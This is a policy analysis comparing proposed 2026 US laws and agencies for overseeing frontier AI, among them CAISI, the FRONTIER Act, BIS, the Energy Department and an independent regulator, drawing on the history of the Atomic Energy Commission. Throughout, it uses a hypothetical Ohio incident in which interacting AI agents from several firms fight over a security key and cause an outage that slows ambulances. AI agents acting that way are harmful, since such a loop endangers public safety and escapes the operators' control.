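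Warner's definition of a frontier model fits the Ohio incident better than most definitions do. It includes a "system combining multiple artificial intelligence models" that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). The Risk Board might therefore treat the whole network of agents as one frontier model. It would then have to decide who provides that model, since four companies each supplied a part and none designed the whole.

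With the weights, NSA staff could run Alder's and Birch's models on the test-bed that the bill would create and see whether the loop recurred. But weights don't record what happened on a particular night, so investigators would still need the logs. If Congress created a subpoena power modeled on the one NIST has for building collapses, the director could demand the logs from all four companies and publish the cause. NIST could not order the noticeboard shut unless Congress added that power too.

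Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on 1 October that a Republican had blocked Warner's AI safety bill, probably this one, in the Senate.

### CAISI in law, without power

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has had an easier time, and its main advantage is that it faces little opposition. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 for it in June, with both parties in favour, according to committee records. Under the bill, only Congress could abolish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at least for five years, whereas any Commerce Secretary can close it now.

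The text that went before the committee, House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which conveniently keeps the initials. It authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Its other main provisions are these:

- The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified tests, and may test foreign adversaries' systems as well.
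- The Secretary may hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual pay rules, with a ceiling tied to the vice president's salary, which is a little under $300,000.
- The director takes part in any White House process on AI policy and may send findings directly to the National Security Council.
- The director may publish evaluations but does not have to.
- The director gets no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".
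- The Secretary may study whether to move the centre within the Commerce Department or make it an agency there, and what authority it should have.

The direct line to the National Security Council could matter a good deal, because CAISI's views seem to have counted for little during the dispute over Anthropic's models. The publishing provision would allow the administration to continue its 2026 halt.

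The strongest objection is to the use restriction, which would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a company's related activities with information that the company gave the centre. This is narrower than the restriction Congress wrote for cybersecurity in 2014, because it protects only the company that supplied the information. If Alder's logs revealed a flaw in Birch's model, a regulator could act against Birch.

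But the restriction would apply to any future regulator too. If Congress later created one and made CAISI its technical arm, CAISI would hold evidence that the regulator could not use. Congress would have to repeal the restriction or give the regulator its own power to collect the same evidence.

The 16 June version of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) said that nothing in it would modify existing requirements to report to government agencies. The 22 June substitute omits that sentence, which adds to the uncertainty. A developer covered by California's incident-reporting law might send a log to CAISI and then argue that the state could no longer use the log's contents. A court would probably reject that argument if the state had obtained the log through its own law, but the earlier wording would have prevented the dispute.

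The substitute also dropped a requirement for the centre to publish its standards and guidelines, and a clause denying new enforcement authority to the Secretary, NIST's director and the head of the centre. The second omission is less important than it looks because the bill grants no such authority.

In the Ohio incident, CAISI could ask Alder and Birch for their logs but would depend on their goodwill to get them. The bill protects information from a "covered entity", meaning one with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate the systems the centre covers. The Ohio firm has shown neither ability, so this clause would not protect its noticeboard records, and its lawyers might advise it to withhold them. CAISI could not order a pause. It could publish an analysis, but it would need Alder's consent to disclose anything Alder had provided.

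At the June meeting Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, offered two amendments, one to raise the authorisation to $100 million a year and one to lift the cap on technical experts. Roll Call reported that he withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee sent the bill forward as an amended substitute, so the final text may differ from the version of 22 June. The tracker Modern Action still listed the committee vote as the latest action in early August, and the full House does not appear to have voted since.

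### A new office in the Commerce Department

A month after the committee vote, Obernolte introduced a much stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It had five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The heads of NIST and BIS are also under secretaries.

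The Under Secretary would write the rules, receive incident reports, and license private inspectors called independent verification organisations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) sets out three tiers of duties. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report critical safety incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed inspector, who can see unredacted records at any time and must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

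The Secretary could then suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received its export letter in June.

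The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary might still avoid it by sending a letter that describes the same model as a diversion risk. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on a similar argument, that hostile military services would obtain the models.

Supporters can fairly argue that the design keeps enforcement out of the laboratory but leaves both under one Secretary, who could lend CAISI's testers to the new office without asking Congress. The sponsors seem to have considered giving CAISI the job. Cybersecurity Dive described a version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill in which CAISI would certify the inspectors and receive their audits, but the July text gives licensing to the Under Secretary. The July bill's summary does not mention CAISI.

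*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, makes the most telling criticism, which is that the new office rests on a single line in the definitions. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the Under Secretary as an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary" and gives that official 180 days to issue three sets of regulations after public comment. BIS already had staff, yet it took more than ten months just to propose its much simpler reporting rule for AI developers in 2024.

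The thresholds could also become outdated. The Under Secretary may raise them by regulation, taking account of gains in training efficiency, but may not lower them. Greater efficiency usually means that a dangerous model needs less computing power, which would sometimes be a reason to lower the thresholds.

The definitions would also make it unclear whether Alder had to report the Ohio incident. Alder would have to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of its model, but it could say that it never lost control because its agent did what the customer had configured it to do. It would have to report the harm itself only if the incident amounted to a catastrophic risk, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An outage that slowed ambulances for a night might not reach either threshold.

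The Under Secretary could see some of Alder's records through its inspector if Alder was in the top tier, but the bill puts no duties on the Ohio firm or the Texas host. The Secretary could suspend Alder's model and Birch's if they posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order to the Chinese developer would not remove the copy in Texas. Nobody would be responsible for explaining how the parts had interacted, although the Under Secretary could piece together an account from the reports submitted.

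Congress has considered a Commerce office for this purpose before. In December 2024, a group of senators led by the Utah Republican Mitt Romney introduced *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, with support from Democrats. The bill never became law, but the idea has survived one change of administration.

### BIS at home

Congress could instead extend the mandate of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, to cover harm inside the United States. BIS has investigators, subpoena power and experience penalizing companies, and it already regulates some technology sold domestically. In January 2025 it banned Chinese and Russian software in the connected systems of new passenger cars, starting with model year 2027. The proposed *Connected Vehicle National Security Review Act* would give the BIS office that does this work a statutory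 basis.

BIS could therefore probably start sooner than a new Under Secretary. Under a domestic mandate it might reach the Ohio firm within hours, since its officials are used to writing to companies that make no controlled item but supply someone who does. They are also used to keeping their reasons private, so Congress would have to subject a domestic regulator to the procedural safeguards that export controls lack. Workload is another problem. Nextgov's *Commerce Department* reports that a previous head of BIS gave lawmakers "an emphatic no" when asked whether it had enough IT resources.

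BIS would be poorly placed to publish the cause of the Ohio failure. Its case files mostly support licences and prosecutions, and an investigator building a case has good reason not to release the evidence early.

### The Energy Department

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join an evaluation programme at the Energy Department and provide code, data and weights on request. They could not release a model without taking part. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

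This arrangement is appealing because of the department's national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons, study pathogens and run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Many of their scientists have the security clearances that CAISI finds hard to obtain for its recruits. Probably no other part of the government is better placed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

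That expertise is less useful for other AI failures. A physicist who can spot a dangerous answer about plutonium has no special insight into why three sets of agents fought over a security key. The department also has reasons to favour the companies it would supervise, because some of them are its partners. In November 2025 Trump ordered it to build a national AI platform for science, called the Genesis Mission, and within weeks it had signed agreements with two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

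After the Ohio incident, the department could demand information from Alder and Birch but would have no authority over the Ohio firm. If a developer refused, the department could threaten it with the daily fine. If Alder complied with the testing programme, the department would have no obvious power to pause its model. Because much of the testing would be classified and the formal reports would go to the developers, the public might never learn the cause.

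### A new regulator with NIST behind it

Congress could copy the arrangement for voting machines, where NIST advises the Election Assistance Commission, which makes the decisions. It would create an AI regulator with all five powers and direct it to rely on NIST for tests and technical advice. Developers could keep sharing unfavorable results with NIST, because a different agency would impose penalties.

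Congress could also give the new regulator jurisdiction over the systems people use, instead of the companies that train models. The regulator could then demand logs from all four firms in the Ohio case, order the noticeboard shut, and require shared tools to have a stop signal. None of the bills in the table defines jurisdiction this way, though each could do so without changing where it places the regulator.

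Several proposals put private bodies between the regulator and the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) recommends a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers, and fund the system with fees from companies that opt in. Developers now choose their own outside evaluators, so assigning auditors would remove the temptation to pick lenient ones. But companies could decline to join, as they can with CAISI's voluntary agreements, and the fees would cover the work only if enough companies opted in.

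A lighter version would let the industry run its own supervisor. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, after the September accord, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton may permit the leading companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the best-known body of this kind, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business because Congress requires most brokers to join and gives the commission authority over FINRA's rules. Without such a statute, an AI body could expel a company, but the company would continue to operate as before.

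The best objection to a new regulator is that it may be independent largely in name. Congress used to protect regulators by putting several commissioners in charge and allowing the president to remove them only for good cause. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent decisions, including *Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A president might be able to stop an AI commission from publishing its findings as easily as the White House stopped CAISI.

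Another problem is that a regulator may have contributed to the failure it is investigating. If the regulator had approved the Ohio firm's tool, its staff would be investigating their own decision. Congress faced this problem in transport. It placed the National Transportation Safety Board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, then voted in 1974 to make the board independent so that investigators would be free to criticise the agencies that regulate aircraft and railways. Under that model, NIST would investigate failures with its own subpoena power and publish their causes, while the regulator would collect reports and order pauses.

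### What happened to the Atomic Energy Commission

The best-known American case for separating a regulator from a promoter comes from nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage private companies to build reactors and also to protect the public from the reactors' hazards. The commission ran laboratories, paid for designs, and licensed the resulting reactors.

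In 1956 a group of companies asked to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers concluded that they lacked the information to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway, and at first declined to publish the advisers' letter. Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in the reactor and some of the fuel melted. Little radiation escaped, and the accident doesn't prove the advisers right about every risk. But the commission wanted to advance its reactor programme, which gave it a reason to discount their advice.

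In 1961 the commission tried to fix the problem internally by separating its regulatory staff from the managers of its development work, but doubts remained. At its 1972 hearings on emergency cooling systems, some of the commission's own researchers testified that they lacked confidence in the standards it had adopted.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on 11 October 1974. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research, development and weapons went to another agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Congress declared that separating licensing from the AEC's other functions was in the public interest.

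The split did not change the regulators' habits quickly. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had inherited much of the AEC's staff. In later decades critics complained instead that an agency judged only on safety had little reason to approve anything new. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy, which moved the agency slightly back towards the AEC's double role.

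The comparison with AI is imperfect, because CAISI neither builds models nor pays companies to build them. But its tasks include promoting American AI abroad, and in July 2025 Trump told the Commerce Department to run a programme promoting AI exports. The conflict lies more with the Secretary than with the testers. Moving supervision from NIST to a new Under Secretary would not remove it, because the Secretary can halt a model under the FRONTIER Act and is also responsible for promoting sales abroad. The Energy Department has a similar conflict. A separate regulator would avoid the conflict at departmental level, but not in the White House.

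The AEC's history suggests that separating promotion from regulation removes a reason to approve bad products but does not give the regulator the staff, money or willingness to stop them.

### What a split would cost

The first argument against a new agency is that it would want to hire CAISI's few dozen staff. If CAISI lost 15 evaluators, it might have to stop testing some kinds of risk altogether. In 1974 Congress guarded against this problem by giving the NRC its own research office and requiring other agencies to supply the research the NRC asked for, but that worked because the national laboratories employed thousands of nuclear specialists.

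A new regulator would also take time to set up. The NRC opened 100 days after Ford signed the law, but it took over an existing regulatory staff. The Election Assistance Commission started from nothing. Congress created it in October 2002, its first commissioners took office in December 2003, and it adopted its first voting-machine guidelines in December 2005. Vacancies later left it without a quorum from late 2010 until January 2015, so it could not adopt new guidelines. If an AI regulator took three years to produce its first rules, they would apply to models that did not exist when Congress passed the law.

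Duplication would be worst during an emergency. On the morning after the Ohio failure, Alder might hear from CAISI under its testing agreement, from BIS about foreign users, from California's emergency office and from the new regulator. U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), drafted in June, could add a cabinet secretary, who would decide which developers must report incidents and then receive the reports. The engineers who understood the loop would have to respond to these agencies while it was still running. The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this by stopping states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Critics could reply that states would lose powers before the new federal office was ready to use its own.

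These costs count most against building everything at once. Congress could begin with an investigation power at NIST and a small rule-making office elsewhere in Commerce, and separate them further if the Secretary's other goals got in the way. But temporary arrangements tend to last, and the AEC spent 20 years regulating the industry it promoted. H.R. 9363 guards against this only weakly, by saying that the Secretary "may" study where CAISI belongs. Changing "may" to "shall" and adding a deadline would force the department to answer that question before the centre's five years ran out.

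Congress has little time left to pass any of these bills. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not become law by then lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them and may name a different agency to take charge.
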